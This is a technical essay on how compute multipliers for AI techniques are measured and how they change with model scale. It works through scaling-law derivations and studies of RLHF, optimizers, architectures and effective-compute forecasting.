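# How compute multipliers change with model scale, and the risks of extrapolating them

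## What a compute multiplier is and how it is calculated

A compute multiplier, or compute-equivalent gain (CEG), is the factor by which training compute would have to increase to improve a model's performance as much as a given AI technique does. The technique could be a new architecture, fine-tuning or a better prompt. For example, if a language model with the technique scores as well as a model without it that was trained with five times as much compute, the technique has a multiplier of 5.

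Compute multipliers are useful because they put different kinds of results on one scale. Ten extra percentage points on a mathematics test may be a very different achievement from ten on a multiple-choice quiz, and neither is easy to compare with a small drop in prediction error. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) proposes converting all of these gains into training compute and gives a procedure for doing so. Forecasters can then calculate a model's "effective compute" as m × C, where C is the compute used to train it and m is the multiplier for the methods it uses.

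A technique's compute multiplier may change with scale, although the calculation above treats it as fixed. A technique with a multiplier of ten for a small model could have a multiplier of sixty, or less than two, for a model trained with 10,000 times the compute. A slight difference between the scaling curves with and without the technique is enough to cause this.

### Training compute and scaling curves

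Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that computers carry out while a developer trains a model. The usual unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP. For a language model, a standard approximation is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, so its training took roughly 3 × 10^23 FLOP. The smaller versions of GPT-3 trained on 300 billion tokens too. Among them only N varies, and the ratio of two models' compute is simply the ratio of their sizes.

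Nearly all of that compute goes into pretraining, during which the model learns to predict the next token across a very large body of text. The result is the base model. Developers then build on it, for instance by fine-tuning it on a smaller set of examples. According to Davidson and colleagues, fine-tuning typically uses less than 1% as much compute as pretraining.

Researchers score a base model by its loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text that it has not seen before. Lower is better. As compute rises, loss falls along a smooth curve that a simple formula describes well:

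L(C) = E + A × C^(−a)

E is the irreducible loss, the part of the error that no amount of compute removes. It exists because even a model of unlimited size could not predict with certainty how a sentence will end. E depends on the text and should be the same for every model tested on it. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) puts E at 1.9 for the web text it used. Other published fits on the same or similar text range from about 1.7 to 2.0.

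The second term is the error that compute can remove. The coefficient A sets its size, and the scaling exponent a sets how quickly it falls as compute increases. For small modern transformers (the architecture behind nearly all current language models), Gundlach and colleagues fitted A = 86.2 and a = 0.093. At 10^16 FLOP, the second term is 2.8 and the total loss is 4.7. With ten times the compute, the term is 2.3 and the loss is 4.2. A tenfold increase in compute therefore removes about a fifth of the removable error, and halving that error takes about 1,700 times the compute.

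Multipliers get so large because these exponents are so small. If a = 0.10, a technique that cuts the removable error by 21% has a multiplier of 10, and one that cuts it in half has a multiplier of about 1,000. For the same reason, a small mistake in measuring the loss causes a large one in the multiplier.

Subtracting E from the loss and plotting the remainder against compute, with both axes logarithmic, gives a straight line with slope −a. Models without the technique give one such line (the baseline curve), and models with it give another. The horizontal distance between the two lines gives the multiplier, because a fixed distance on a logarithmic axis represents a fixed ratio. If the lines are parallel, the multiplier is the same at every scale, and researchers call the technique scale-invariant. Lines with different slopes converge or diverge as compute increases, so the multiplier changes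 with scale.

### The four-step calculation

Davidson and colleagues define the CEG through four steps:

1. Measure the performance p of a model trained with compute C, without the technique.
2. Measure the performance p* of a model trained with the same compute C, with the technique.
3. Estimate the compute C′ that a model without the technique would need to reach p*.
4. Divide. The CEG is C′/C.

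The definition requires compute-optimal training throughout, meaning that the developer splits compute between model size and training text so that C is the least compute needed to reach performance p. If a developer instead trains a huge model on too little text, the model performs worse than the same compute would have allowed, which makes scaling look less effective and the technique look better by comparison.

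One example is chain-of-thought prompting, in which the user shows the model worked reasoning so that it reasons step by step before it answers. Davidson and colleagues first estimated its CEG from PaLM, a family of Google language models whose largest member, at 540 billion parameters, was trained on too little text for its size. They got about 9 on two mathematics benchmarks. They then repeated the estimate with data on newer models, which they expected to be better trained, and got between 1.2 and 2 on seven out of eight datasets. On the eighth, the larger model without the prompting did worse than the smaller one, which made the estimate meaningless. Part of the drop probably comes from the tasks, since the second set involved less mathematics. Still, the change of baseline is reason enough to distrust a figure of 9 quoted without naming the models it came from.

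Steps 1, 2 and 4 require only measurement and division. Step 3 is harder because usually nobody has trained a model with exactly C′. If researchers have tested the untreated models at three or more scales, they can fit a curve through the results and read off the compute at which it reaches p*. With fewer points, they have to rely more on an assumed shape for the curve. For example, Davidson and colleagues looked at a technique for checking solutions to mathematics problems that raised accuracy by about 8 percentage points. A model with roughly 200 times the pretraining compute had raised accuracy by 20 points, from 52% to 72%. If accuracy rises linearly with the logarithm of compute, then 8 points correspond to a factor of 200^(8/20), or about 8.

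That assumption can be badly wrong. Minerva is a version of PaLM with further training on carefully cleaned scientific and mathematical text. Using the same straight-line method, Davidson and colleagues estimated the CEG of that training at 1,700 on MATH, a benchmark of hard mathematics problems. Adding majority voting, where the model produces many answers and submits the most common one, raised the estimate to 1.2 million. Davidson and colleagues considered some of these estimates implausibly high and suspected that the straight line did not capture how the scores scale.

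### A lower bound from two models

Comparing two models can give a lower bound on the CEG without curve-fitting. If a small model with the technique outperforms a larger model without it, the CEG must exceed the ratio of the larger model's training compute to the smaller's. For example, Minerva with 8 billion parameters beat plain PaLM with 540 billion on MATH. All the PaLM models trained on the same amount of text, so their compute was roughly proportional to their parameter counts, which gives a CEG of more than 67. This bound is far lower than the estimate of 1,700, but much safer.

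Davidson and colleagues require the smaller model to have the technique, and the larger model to lack it and to have used more training compute. Where possible, the smaller model should score strictly higher, and the two should share an architecture and training method. If the smaller model scores just below the larger one, they accept the compute ratio as a rough point estimate instead of a bound. The reasoning holds only if models without the technique keep improving as they grow.

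A bound of this kind can't exceed the size ratio between the largest and smallest models tested. On SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, the 6.7-billion-parameter GPT-3 with a few solved examples in its prompt beat the 175-billion version without examples. The CEG there is above 26, but how far above is unknown because there was no larger GPT-3 to compare against. On two other benchmarks, the same technique only lifted the 6.7-billion model past the 13-billion one, for a CEG of about 2. For each benchmark, Davidson and colleagues generally use the highest CEG from any acceptable pair of models, which raises their estimates. They also say they left out some fairness, alignment and safety benchmarks because these are less related to capability.

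### The InstructGPT estimate

The most striking figure in their survey is for InstructGPT, which OpenAI introduced in early 2022. GPT-3 had learned to continue text rather than to do what a user asks. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) trained it to follow instructions in three stages. First, they fine-tuned it on demonstrations of good answers to about 13,000 prompts. Next, hired labelers ranked several answers to the same prompt, and the researchers trained a separate "reward model" to predict the rankings. Finally, they used reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, to make the language model produce answers that the reward model scored highly. The last two stages together are called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

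They did this at 1.3 billion, 6 billion and 175 billion parameters. Labelers preferred the outputs of the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, even when the researchers gave GPT-3 a prompt that helped it follow instructions.

Ouyang and colleagues report that training the largest InstructGPT model took 60 petaflop/s-days (one such unit is 10^15 operations a second for a day), compared with 3,640 for GPT-3 itself. They concluded that RLHF did more for users than a hundredfold increase in model size. OpenAI's explanation, in its announcement *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), is that the training "unlocks" abilities that GPT-3 already had but that users struggled to draw out by prompting. If so, the multiplier measures how much of the base model's ability on this kind of task had been unused, which could well differ from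 one base model to the next.

The two-model shortcut applied to this result gives a CEG of more than about 130, the ratio of 175 billion to 1.3 billion parameters. Davidson and colleagues instead assessed the method's two stages separately. They judged from the published preference rates that fine-tuning on demonstrations improved on a well-prompted GPT-3 by more than a 30-fold increase in size would, and that RLHF improved on the fine-tuned model by more than a 130-fold increase would. They multiplied 30 by 130 and reported a CEG of over 3,900 for instruction following. However, a footnote to the same passage gives the calculation as 4 × 130 = 520, which is inconsistent with the reported figure.

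But the GPT-3 models in the comparison spanned a factor of only about 130 in compute. If trained on the same amount of text, an untreated model with 3,900 times the compute of the smallest one would have about 5 trillion parameters. Nobody had trained a GPT-3 that large, and the data provide no evidence of how well it would have performed.

The figure comes from a chain. An RLHF model trained with compute C performs like a fine-tuned model trained with 130C. That fine-tuned model performs in turn like a prompted GPT-3 trained with 30 times as much again. Written out, the combined multiplier is

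m(C) = m_RLHF(C) × m_fine-tuning(130C)

and the second factor has to be the multiplier of fine-tuning at 130C. If C belongs to the 1.3-billion model, that means fine-tuning applied to the 175-billion model. A factor of 30, however, matches the step from 6 billion parameters to 175 billion, and so describes what fine-tuning did for a much smaller model. Putting 30 into the formula assumes that fine-tuning has the same multiplier at both sizes. There is a separate worry about multiplying gains together, namely that techniques overlap, but it carries less weight here because the RLHF figure already takes the fine-tuned model as its starting point. The assumption of constancy is what has to bear the load.

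Davidson and colleagues give the number little weight. They call the preference measure overly optimistic because the reinforcement learning optimizes for human preference. On three language benchmarks (TruthfulQA, which tests for common falsehoods, and two summarization tasks), they report that the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, for a CEG above 130. On many other benchmarks they found no gain.

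Ouyang and colleagues trained two variants, one of which kept some of the original pretraining text in the mix. They note that the 1.3-billion-parameter model of that variant did slightly worse on TruthfulQA than a GPT-3 of the same size. The CEG above 130 listed for TruthfulQA must therefore refer to the other variant, or else GPT-3's own score hardly improved with size. Even the variant with the pretraining mix lagged behind GPT-3 on two reading-comprehension benchmarks and on translation. Researchers call such a loss an alignment tax. It corresponds to a CEG below 1, as if the model had been pretrained with less compute. One technique on one family of models can thus have a multiplier of less than 1 or more than 100, depending on the test.

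### When the two curves have different slopes

How much would it matter if a multiplier were not constant? For loss curves of the kind described above, a short derivation gives the answer. Suppose that models with and without the technique both follow power laws with the same irreducible loss E, but with different exponents:

without the technique: L = E + A × C^(−a)

with the technique: L = E + B × C^(−b)

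The multiplier m at compute C is the number that makes the baseline's loss at m × C equal to the technique's loss at C. E appears on both sides and cancels, leaving

A × (m × C)^(−a) = B × C^(−b)

and therefore

m(C) = (A/B)^(1/a) × C^(b/a − 1)

Take logarithms, and subtract the same expression at some reference compute C0 where someone has measured the multiplier. The constants A and B drop out:

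log m(C) = log m(C0) + (b/a − 1) × log(C/C0)

How the multiplier changes with scale depends on the ratio of the two exponents. If b equals a, the last term vanishes and the multiplier keeps its measured value at every scale. If b is larger than a, the technique makes loss fall faster with compute, so the multiplier grows. If b is smaller, the multiplier shrinks.

Take a baseline exponent of 0.10 and a technique with a measured multiplier of 10 at C0:

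| Exponent with the technique (b) | Multiplier at C0 | At 100 × C0 | At 10,000 × C0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 10 | 25 | 63 |
| 0.10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.08 | 10 | 4.0 | 1.6 |

A researcher who tested only at C0 would measure a multiplier of 10 in all three rows. At 10,000 × C0, the multipliers in the top and bottom rows differ by a factor of 40, even though the exponent changes by only 0.02 in either direction. In the bottom row, the lines cross at 100,000 × C0, and beyond that point the technique does harm despite the tenfold gain measured at C0.

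The same formula gives a rough estimate of the gap in the InstructGPT chain, though this is only an illustration because preference rates do not follow a power law. If b/a were 0.8 for the fine-tuning multiplier, the multiplier would fall from 30 at C to about 11 at 130C, and the product would be near 1,500 instead of 3,900. If b/a were 1.2, the multiplier would rise to about 79, and the product would be more than 10,000.

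The formula requires both sets of models to have the same E. This is a reasonable assumption when the models are evaluated on the same test text and differ only in architecture or training method. Benchmark scores and preference rates have no obvious equivalent of E, so for those measures the formula is at best a guide to how a multiplier might behave.

### Two directions of measurement

The multiplier defined so far measures how much more compute the baseline needs to match the technique. It can also be defined by how much less compute the technique needs to match the baseline. Davidson and colleagues point out that the second definition is equally valid and that the two give different values unless the technique is scale-invariant.

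In the example with b = 0.12, if a model is trained with the technique using compute C0, the baseline needs 10 × C0 to reach the same loss, so the multiplier is 10. If the baseline is trained with C0 instead, the technique reaches the baseline's loss with C0/6.8, a saving of a factor of 6.8. Both numbers are correct for the same two curves, and both appear to describe the same compute.

The two multipliers differ because they are measured at different levels of loss. The first compares the models at the low loss that the technique reaches with C0, and the second at the higher loss that the baseline reaches with C0. When the lines diverge as compute increases, the gap between them is wider at the lower loss. Both calculations give the same multiplier if they are made at the same loss. For example, if the second calculation starts from a baseline trained with 10 × C0, the saving is exactly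 10.

For two power laws with the same E, if the multiplier at some compute is m, the saving at that compute is m^(a/b). With b = 0.08, the saving is larger than the multiplier, and a multiplier of 10 at C0 corresponds to a saving of 17.8. The gap can be wider at larger compute. With b = 0.12, at 10,000 × C0, the multiplier is 63 and the saving is about 32. Someone who compares a multiplier from one paper with a saving from another could therefore be off by a factor of two, even without measurement error.

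### The CEG function

Gundlach and colleagues distinguish between a CEG function and a CEG multiplier. The function, f(C), gives the gain at every level of compute, and a multiplier is its value at one chosen level. They define f(C) as the factor by which the new method reduces the compute needed, so a model trained by the old method with compute C performs as well as one trained by the new method with C/f(C). One could equally define a function in the other direction, as the formula above does with m(C). A scale-invariant technique has a constant function, so one measurement gives its multiplier at every scale. For any other technique, the multiplier varies with scale, so a reported value is incomplete without the compute level it applies to.

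For example, their own experiments compared transformers with LSTMs, an older type of neural network that was standard for language before 2017. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a loss of 5.3, and 29 times as much to reach 4.4. Both figures are proper CEG multipliers for the same change of architecture. The fitted exponents are 0.067 for the LSTM and 0.093 for the transformer, a ratio of about 1.39. The two-curve formula then implies that the multiplier grows by a factor of about 2.4 for every tenfold increase in the transformer's compute, which agrees well with the two measured gaps. The models had at most 29 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards, so these results don't show how far the pattern extends to larger models.

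The function also depends on the reference algorithm, the older method used as the baseline. Comparing the transformer with something other than an LSTM may change both the values and the trend. The function may be undefined at some levels of performance. If the older method stops improving at a certain level, no amount of compute will get it past that level, so the ratio can't be calculated beyond it.

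Davidson and colleagues avoid extrapolating by calculating each CEG at the scale of the experiments in the paper that introduced the technique, and they note that it may differ at other scales. But those papers used models of very different sizes, from a few hundred million to well over a hundred billion parameters. If gains change with scale, a ranking of techniques by CEG partly reflects the size of the models they were tested on.

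## The case for a single constant multiplier

Many people in the field quote one multiplier for a technique at every scale, and some define the term to require a constant gain. The 2023 blog post *Compute Multipliers* reserves the name for discoveries that improve efficiency "across all model scales". A 20% gain of this kind is worth as much as 20% more chips, whatever size of model the developer trains. The post gives the example of a company with 4,000 chips at $25,000 each, for which a 5% multiplier saves about $5 million. The estimate is only correct if the gain is still 5% for the company's next model.

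One reason to use a single constant multiplier is that experiments suggest many techniques shift the scaling curve without changing its slope. Another is that forecasters need a common unit for progress in hardware and in methods.

### Techniques that leave the slope alone

The evidence predates large language models. *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (Hestness et al., 2017) plotted error against the amount of training data for several applications of deep learning. Error followed a power law in each one, with an exponent that depended on the application. Better architectures and optimizers (the rules for adjusting a model's parameters during training) lowered the curve without changing the exponent. *Data Scaling Laws in NMT* (Bansal et al., 2022) found much the same for machine translation, where most of the changes tested in the training setup multiplied the curve by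 a constant and barely affected the exponent.

Parallel lines give a constant multiplier for data, just as they do for compute. For example, if the exponent is 0.3, a technique that cuts the removable error by 10% has the same effect as 42% more data at every scale.

Bansal and colleagues also discuss why the slope might be so stable. One conjecture is that the exponent reflects the "dimension of the data manifold", which is roughly the number of independent ways the data can vary. A new architecture doesn't change the data, so it might not change the slope. If the conjecture is right, it gives a reason to expect the slope to stay constant beyond the range anyone has tested, which a fitted curve can't do by itself.

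Both studies measured the effect of data rather than compute, but more recent work on optimizers for language models measures compute directly. *Improving Neural Network Training by Decoupling the Magnitude and Direction* (2026) compares AdamW, the usual choice, with the newer optimizer Muon and a variant, MuonMD. The fitted exponents were nearly identical, at about 0.05. To reach the same loss, AdamW needed 1.55 times as much compute as Muon and 2.01 times as much as MuonMD, both with narrow error bars. *Muon* (2025) reports that Muon needs 48–52% of AdamW's compute, and that the saving is consistent across model sizes and slightly greater for larger models.

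Some comparisons suggest that the multiplier changes with scale. In *Muon in Associative Memory Learning* (2026), loss fell faster with data under Muon than under SGD, an older, simpler optimizer, for a model of about 100 million parameters. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (2025) gives separate scaling laws for Muon and AdamW with different exponents, which imply that AdamW overtakes Muon by 7 billion parameters. This reversal is weak evidence against a constant multiplier. The implied gap in loss at that size is only about 0.002 (assuming 20 tokens per parameter), while the typical errors of the two fits are 0.003 and 0.005. The fits also have different irreducible losses, 1.73 and 1.81, which should be equal for models tested on the same text.

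The choice of reference algorithm may explain much of the disagreement. Muon's advantage looks roughly constant against AdamW, which is already a good optimizer, but grows against SGD. Similarly, for architectures, Gundlach and colleagues found a clear difference in slope between LSTMs and transformers, but judged later changes to the transformer to be nearly scale-invariant. The evidence for a constant multiplier is therefore stronger when a change refines a good method than when it replaces a poor one.

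### Constant progress in language modeling

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, estimated how quickly methods for pretraining have improved. They started from a scaling law with separate terms for parameters N and training data D:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

They then assumed that better methods act like extra parameters and extra data, which grow at constant rates:

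N_eff = N × exp(g_N × t)

D_eff = D × exp(g_D × t)

Here t is the number of years since a reference date. A model built in year t has the loss that an older model would have had with N_eff parameters and D_eff tokens. The exponents α and β do not change with t.

Since compute is proportional to N × D, effective compute is

C_eff = C × exp((g_N + g_D) × t)

The multiplier on the right depends on t but not on C, so a given year's methods multiply compute by the same factor for a tiny model and a frontier model. This is exact if developers always divide compute optimally between parameters and data, because every way of dividing C corresponds to a way of dividing C_eff.

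The researchers fitted variants of this model to about 230 language models from 2012 to 2023, using published losses on three standard collections of text. In their preferred variant, better methods alone doubled effective compute every 6.1 months, with a 90% confidence interval of 3.3 to 11.3 months. Pooling the variants gave a doubling time of 7.5 months, with a 95% interval of 1.7 to 22.5. At the pooled rate, progress between 2014 and 2023 was equivalent to using about 22,000 times more compute. The preferred variant omits E because the researchers could not estimate it precisely from the data, but including it only shortened the doubling time to 5.4 months.

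Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues also considered whether progress had come through changing exponents, and concluded that the effect was negligible. Their main evidence is a variant of their model in which all progress comes from exponents that change with the calendar year. It predicted held-out results about as badly as a model with no progress.

However, their table of errors shows that this is only true when the fitting procedure penalizes large coefficients. Without the penalty, the variant's error falls from about 0.064 to 0.051, much closer to the preferred variant's 0.048. The penalty matters because the exponents in the paper's formula, as written, depend on the logarithm of the year. The natural logarithm of 2023 is only about 0.005 larger than that of 2012, so the exponents can hardly change unless the coefficient is large.

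Another variant differs from the preferred one only in giving transformers and older architectures separate exponents. Its error was lower at every penalty setting, at 0.044–0.045 compared with 0.047–0.048. But the differences are small, the data are noisy, and the researchers say the alternatives fit about equally well. The historical record is compatible with constant exponents but provides little evidence for them.

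Their estimate for the transformer shows how much the assumed form matters. They put the gain over older architectures at 8.4 for a budget of 10^22 FLOP and 9.6 for 10^25, an increase of about 5% per order of magnitude. In the experiments of Gundlach and colleagues, the transformer's gain over the LSTM grew by a factor of about 2.4 per order of magnitude. The two studies used different baselines and very different model sizes, but the first study also assumed that the transformer cuts removable loss by the same percentage at every scale, which leaves little room for the multiplier to change.

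Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues don't claim that their multiplier holds everywhere. They never observed a gain as large as 22,000 between actual models, and they say their work gives no compelling evidence that modern methods could make an extremely small model match a much larger one. They also calculated the gain from one innovation whose value depends on scale, the improved rule for dividing compute between parameters and data that researchers adopted in 2022. The gain was a factor of 1.25 at GPT-2's scale and 1.6 at PaLM's.

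### Capability as a straight line

A model's loss on Wikipedia articles is a poor guide to whether it can write software or solve mathematics problems, and most individual benchmarks become too easy within a few years. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain et al., 2025) therefore combines 38 benchmarks into one scale. It assumes that a model's score on a benchmark is an S-shaped function of the gap between the model's capability and the benchmark's difficulty, and estimates both quantities from 1,324 scores from 179 models. On this scale, the original GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65. The estimates use no information about compute or release dates.

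They then related capability to training compute F with a straight line:

capability = k × ln F + q

The slope k measures how much capability rises with compute, and the intercept q measures the quality of the methods. Progress raises q but doesn't change k. If q rises by Δq, the compute needed to reach any level of capability falls by a factor of exp(Δq/k). As in the earlier model, this factor is the same at every scale.

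The estimate of k comes from three generations of Meta's Llama models, because models within a generation share a training recipe and differ mainly in compute. The average k was 0.168. Among the most capable models at each date, q rose by 0.297 a year. The central estimate is therefore that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of about 6 each year (exp(0.297/0.168)).

The uncertainty is very large, with estimates from 1 to 50. When the researchers instead followed the models with the highest q at each date, they got a central estimate of 9 and a range of 3 to 40. Most of the uncertainty comes from k, which sits in the denominator of an exponent:

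| Models used to estimate the slope | k | Yearly fall in compute needed (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 0.18 | 5× (2–10) |
| LLaMA 2 | 0.20 | 4× (1–10) |
| LLaMA 3.1 | 0.12 | 20× (7–50) |
| All models with compute estimates | 0.22 | 2.7× (1.1–6.5) |

The last row probably understates progress in methods. Newer models tend to have both more compute and better methods, so a line fitted to all of them attributes some of the gains from methods to compute.

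The other rows raise a more basic problem. If progress never changed the slope, the three generations should have the same k, but the estimate for LLaMA 3.1 is 60% of the estimate for LLaMA 2. Taken literally, this means that LLaMA 3.1's multiplier relative to LLaMA 2 shrinks by a factor of 2.5 with each tenfold increase in compute. The difference may be noise, since each generation contributes only four models. Ho, Denain and colleagues are suspicious of the LLaMA 3.1 figure but found no strong reason to leave it out.

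An appendix to the paper considers what would follow if progress did change k. The saving in compute would then depend on the level of capability, and the gain in capability from better methods would depend on the compute budget. For example, if k rose by 20%, from 0.168 to about 0.202, a developer with 10,000 times as much compute as another would gain 0.31 more units of capability than the other from the same innovation, which is about as much as better methods now add in a year.

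Whether progress depends on scale matters for the idea of a software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve AI methods without needing much more hardware. Better methods add the same amount of capability at every compute budget if progress is scale-invariant, but add more at large budgets than at small ones if progress raises k. Researchers would need successive frontier models at widely separated levels of compute to tell which is true, and Ho, Denain and colleagues did not have enough of them. In their main results, they assume that scale makes no difference.

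### Effective compute as a forecasting unit

Forecasters have to combine several trends, such as spending on chips, the price of chips and the quality of methods. Constant multipliers make this easy because everything multiplies into a single number.

*GATE* (Erdil, Potlogea and colleagues, 2025), Epoch AI's model of how AI could affect the economy, uses effective compute in this way. Hardware efficiency H is the number of operations per year that a dollar of hardware can perform, and software efficiency S is the number of effective operations that each real operation is worth. One effective operation per year therefore costs 1/(H × S) dollars. A $30,000 H100 chip performs about 3 × 10^22 operations a year, or 10^18 per dollar. If better methods raised S from 1 to 6, each dollar already spent on that chip would provide 6 × 10^18 effective operations a year. Better hardware, by contrast, only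 helps with chips bought afterwards.

The rest of the model uses effective compute to determine what share of economic tasks AI can perform. *GATE* describes it as a "sufficient statistic" for AI capabilities, meaning that someone who knows the effective compute needs no further detail about hardware or methods. S varies with time but not with the size of the training run. Erdil and colleagues list this among the model's limitations because it reduces progress in methods to one dimension and misses how improvements may vary with scale. The model also leaves out the availability and quality of data.

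*What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?*, a post from the AI safety organization Redwood Research, applies the unit to a more extreme case, the first year after AI systems take over AI research completely. The author's median guess is that effective compute would grow by six orders of magnitude in that year. The post converts each order of magnitude into three times as many copies of the AI, 1.25 times the speed, and a gain in ability of about 1.2 standard deviations, measured on the spread among human professionals. Six orders of magnitude would then mean roughly 700 times as many copies, almost four times the speed, and a gain of 7.2 standard deviations.

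The conversion to human ability comes partly from examination results. GPT-4 scored about one standard deviation higher than GPT-3.5 and had perhaps 10 to 30 times its effective compute. Other comparisons in the post suggest up to 6 standard deviations per order of magnitude, and the author calls the estimate speculative, with "huge error bars". The forecast also assumes that an order of magnitude of effective compute means the same thing throughout. Nobody could check this directly, because that would require training a model with current methods and a million times as much compute. The post also offers an alternative measure, years of progress at the earlier rate, which gives a median of about five. This avoids the hypothetical baseline, but the effect of five more years of progress is just as hard to predict.

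### Constancy as an approximation

A defender of constant multipliers doesn't have to claim that slopes never change. A constant could still be a good approximation over the range that matters. If r is the ratio of the exponent with the technique to the exponent without it, the two-curve formula says that multiplying compute by 10^n multiplies the technique's multiplier by 10^(n(r − 1)):

| Exponent ratio r | 10× compute | 100× | 1,000× | 10,000× | 1,000,000× |
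|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.05 | 1.12 | 1.26 | 1.41 | 1.58 | 2.0 |
| 1.20 | 1.58 | 2.5 | 4.0 | 6.3 | 16 |

A ratio of 1.05 therefore changes the multiplier by about 12% per order of magnitude, and a ratio of 1.2 changes it by about 58%. How far a researcher can extrapolate depends on how large an error is acceptable. An error of a factor of two may be tolerable for a broad forecast, because the estimates of yearly progress above range from 1 to 50, and a factor of two in effective compute corresponds to less than 0.4 standard deviations in the Redwood post's conversion. A constant multiplier stays within that error for six orders of magnitude if the ratio is 1.05, but only for one and a half if it is 1.2.

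Choosing between techniques requires more precision. The savings from Muon and MuonMD differ by about 30%, and an error of that size builds up after compute grows by 2.3 orders of magnitude if the exponent ratio is 1.05, or by a factor of about 4 if it is 1.2. Small multipliers can also disappear. If Muon's exponent were 5% lower than AdamW's, its multiplier of 1.55 would fall to 1 after 3.8 orders of magnitude. If it were 20% lower, this would take slightly less than one order of magnitude.

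Those distances are realistic. The model with 810 million active parameters in the MuonMD experiments used about 2 × 10^20 FLOP, and a training run of 10^25 FLOP is 4.7 orders of magnitude larger. Exponents of 0.046 and 0.054 would both round to 0.05, but their ratio is 1.17. The fitted values may well be closer than that, but a match to two decimal places can't show that a multiplier will hold over such an extrapolation. The paper's fits also omit the irreducible loss, which makes the exponents smaller and real differences between them harder to see.

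Forecasts of effective compute cover many techniques, so it also matters how their effects on the scaling exponent combine. If sixteen techniques each raised the exponent by 5%, together they would more than double it, and no constant multiplier would be a good approximation for long. If each technique was equally likely to raise or lower the exponent by 5%, most of the changes would cancel, and the typical net change would be about 20%. A forecaster who uses a constant multiplier is therefore relying mainly on these changes not all going in the same direction, and less on each technique being scale-invariant.

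## The case that gains grow with model size

A technique can be more valuable for larger models for two reasons. First, it can steepen the scaling curve, so that loss falls faster with compute. The two-curve formula then gives a multiplier that rises by the same factor with every tenfold increase in compute. Second, a prompt or a round of fine-tuning can bring out abilities that the base model learned in pretraining but rarely shows. A small model has few such abilities, so the technique does nothing for it or even harms it.

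Researchers can detect a steeper curve in small experiments by measuring its slope across a range of cheap models. Such experiments may not reveal unused ability, because the multiplier could stay near 1 at every size a researcher can afford to test, then jump at a larger size. Most of the evidence for steeper curves comes from pretraining, and most of the evidence for unused ability comes from prompting and post-training (everything a developer does to a model after pretraining).

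### From LSTMs to transformers

Gundlach and colleagues wanted to know where the 22,000-fold gain estimated by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues had come from. They began with a transformer of 3.6 million parameters, swapped one component at a time for an alternative, and measured how much the better version saved in reaching a loss of 5.3:

| Change | Compute multiplier |
|---|---|
| Newer activation function (SwiGLU instead of GeLU) | 1.17 |
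| Newer way of encoding word positions (rotary instead of sinusoidal) | 1.44 |
| Normalizing before each layer's computation instead of after it | 1.87 |
| Newer learning-rate schedule | under 1.05 |
| AdamW optimizer instead of SGD | 1.67 |

None of these comes close to explaining a factor of 22,000. The full change from an LSTM to a modern transformer gave a factor of 7.9 at this scale. Adding generous estimates from other papers for better data, better tokenizers (the programs that cut text into tokens) and mixture-of-experts designs brings the total to about 76, which leaves a factor of 290 unexplained.

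The researchers suspected that some of the gains grow with compute, so they trained three families of models on C4, a collection of web text. One was a modern transformer and one was an LSTM. The third was a "retro" transformer, with the activation function, position encoding, normalization and learning-rate schedule of the early designs. The transformers had 1.6 to 29 million parameters and the LSTMs 1.6 to 20.5 million. A badly chosen learning rate can ruin a comparison like this, so the researchers tried eight rates at each of eleven model widths, separately for each family, and fitted a rule to the best ones. They trained on 40 tokens per parameter, twice the usual recommendation, to be sure that no run stopped before its most efficient point. They then took the lowest loss that any model in a family had reached at each level of compute, subtracted an irreducible loss of 1.9, and fitted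 a power law:

| Family | Scaling exponent | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Modern transformer | 0.093 | 86.2 |
| Retro transformer | 0.089 | 74.9 |
| LSTM | 0.067 | 39.7 |

The transformer's multiplier grows from 7.9 to 29 between the two loss thresholds given earlier because the LSTM's slope is shallower. Extending the lines to the compute budgets of 2017, when the transformer appeared, gives a multiplier of about 77, a little higher than earlier estimates, one of which was 20 to 50 at around 10^19 FLOP.

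The lines for the two transformers are nearly parallel, and Gundlach and colleagues conclude that the changes made since 2017 are scale-invariant. They also found little difference in slope between SGD and AdamW. But even the small difference between exponents of 0.093 and 0.089 implies a multiplier that grows by 11% with each tenfold increase in compute, or by a factor of about 1.9 between 10^16 FLOP and a 2023 budget. The researchers also tested the four changes at multiple scales only as a bundle, so a change that flattens the curve could be masking one that steepens it.

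Together, the changes produced a smaller gain than the product of their separate gains. For the step from retro to modern, that product is 3.55, but the fitted lines give 1.33. For the full step from LSTM to modern transformer, the product is 21.7 and the fitted lines give 7.9. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it performs worse than it did among the parts it was built for. Swapping one part at a time therefore exaggerates what each replacement contributed. The size of the shortfall depends on whether one uses the fitted lines or the individual training curves. The curves give 2.7 for retro to modern, which is much closer to 3.55, and 5.9 for LSTM to modern. The lines were fitted only to points above 10^16 FLOP, whereas the modern transformer reaches a loss of 5.3 at about 10^15, so the figures of 1.33 and 7.9 come from extending the lines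 below the fitted range.

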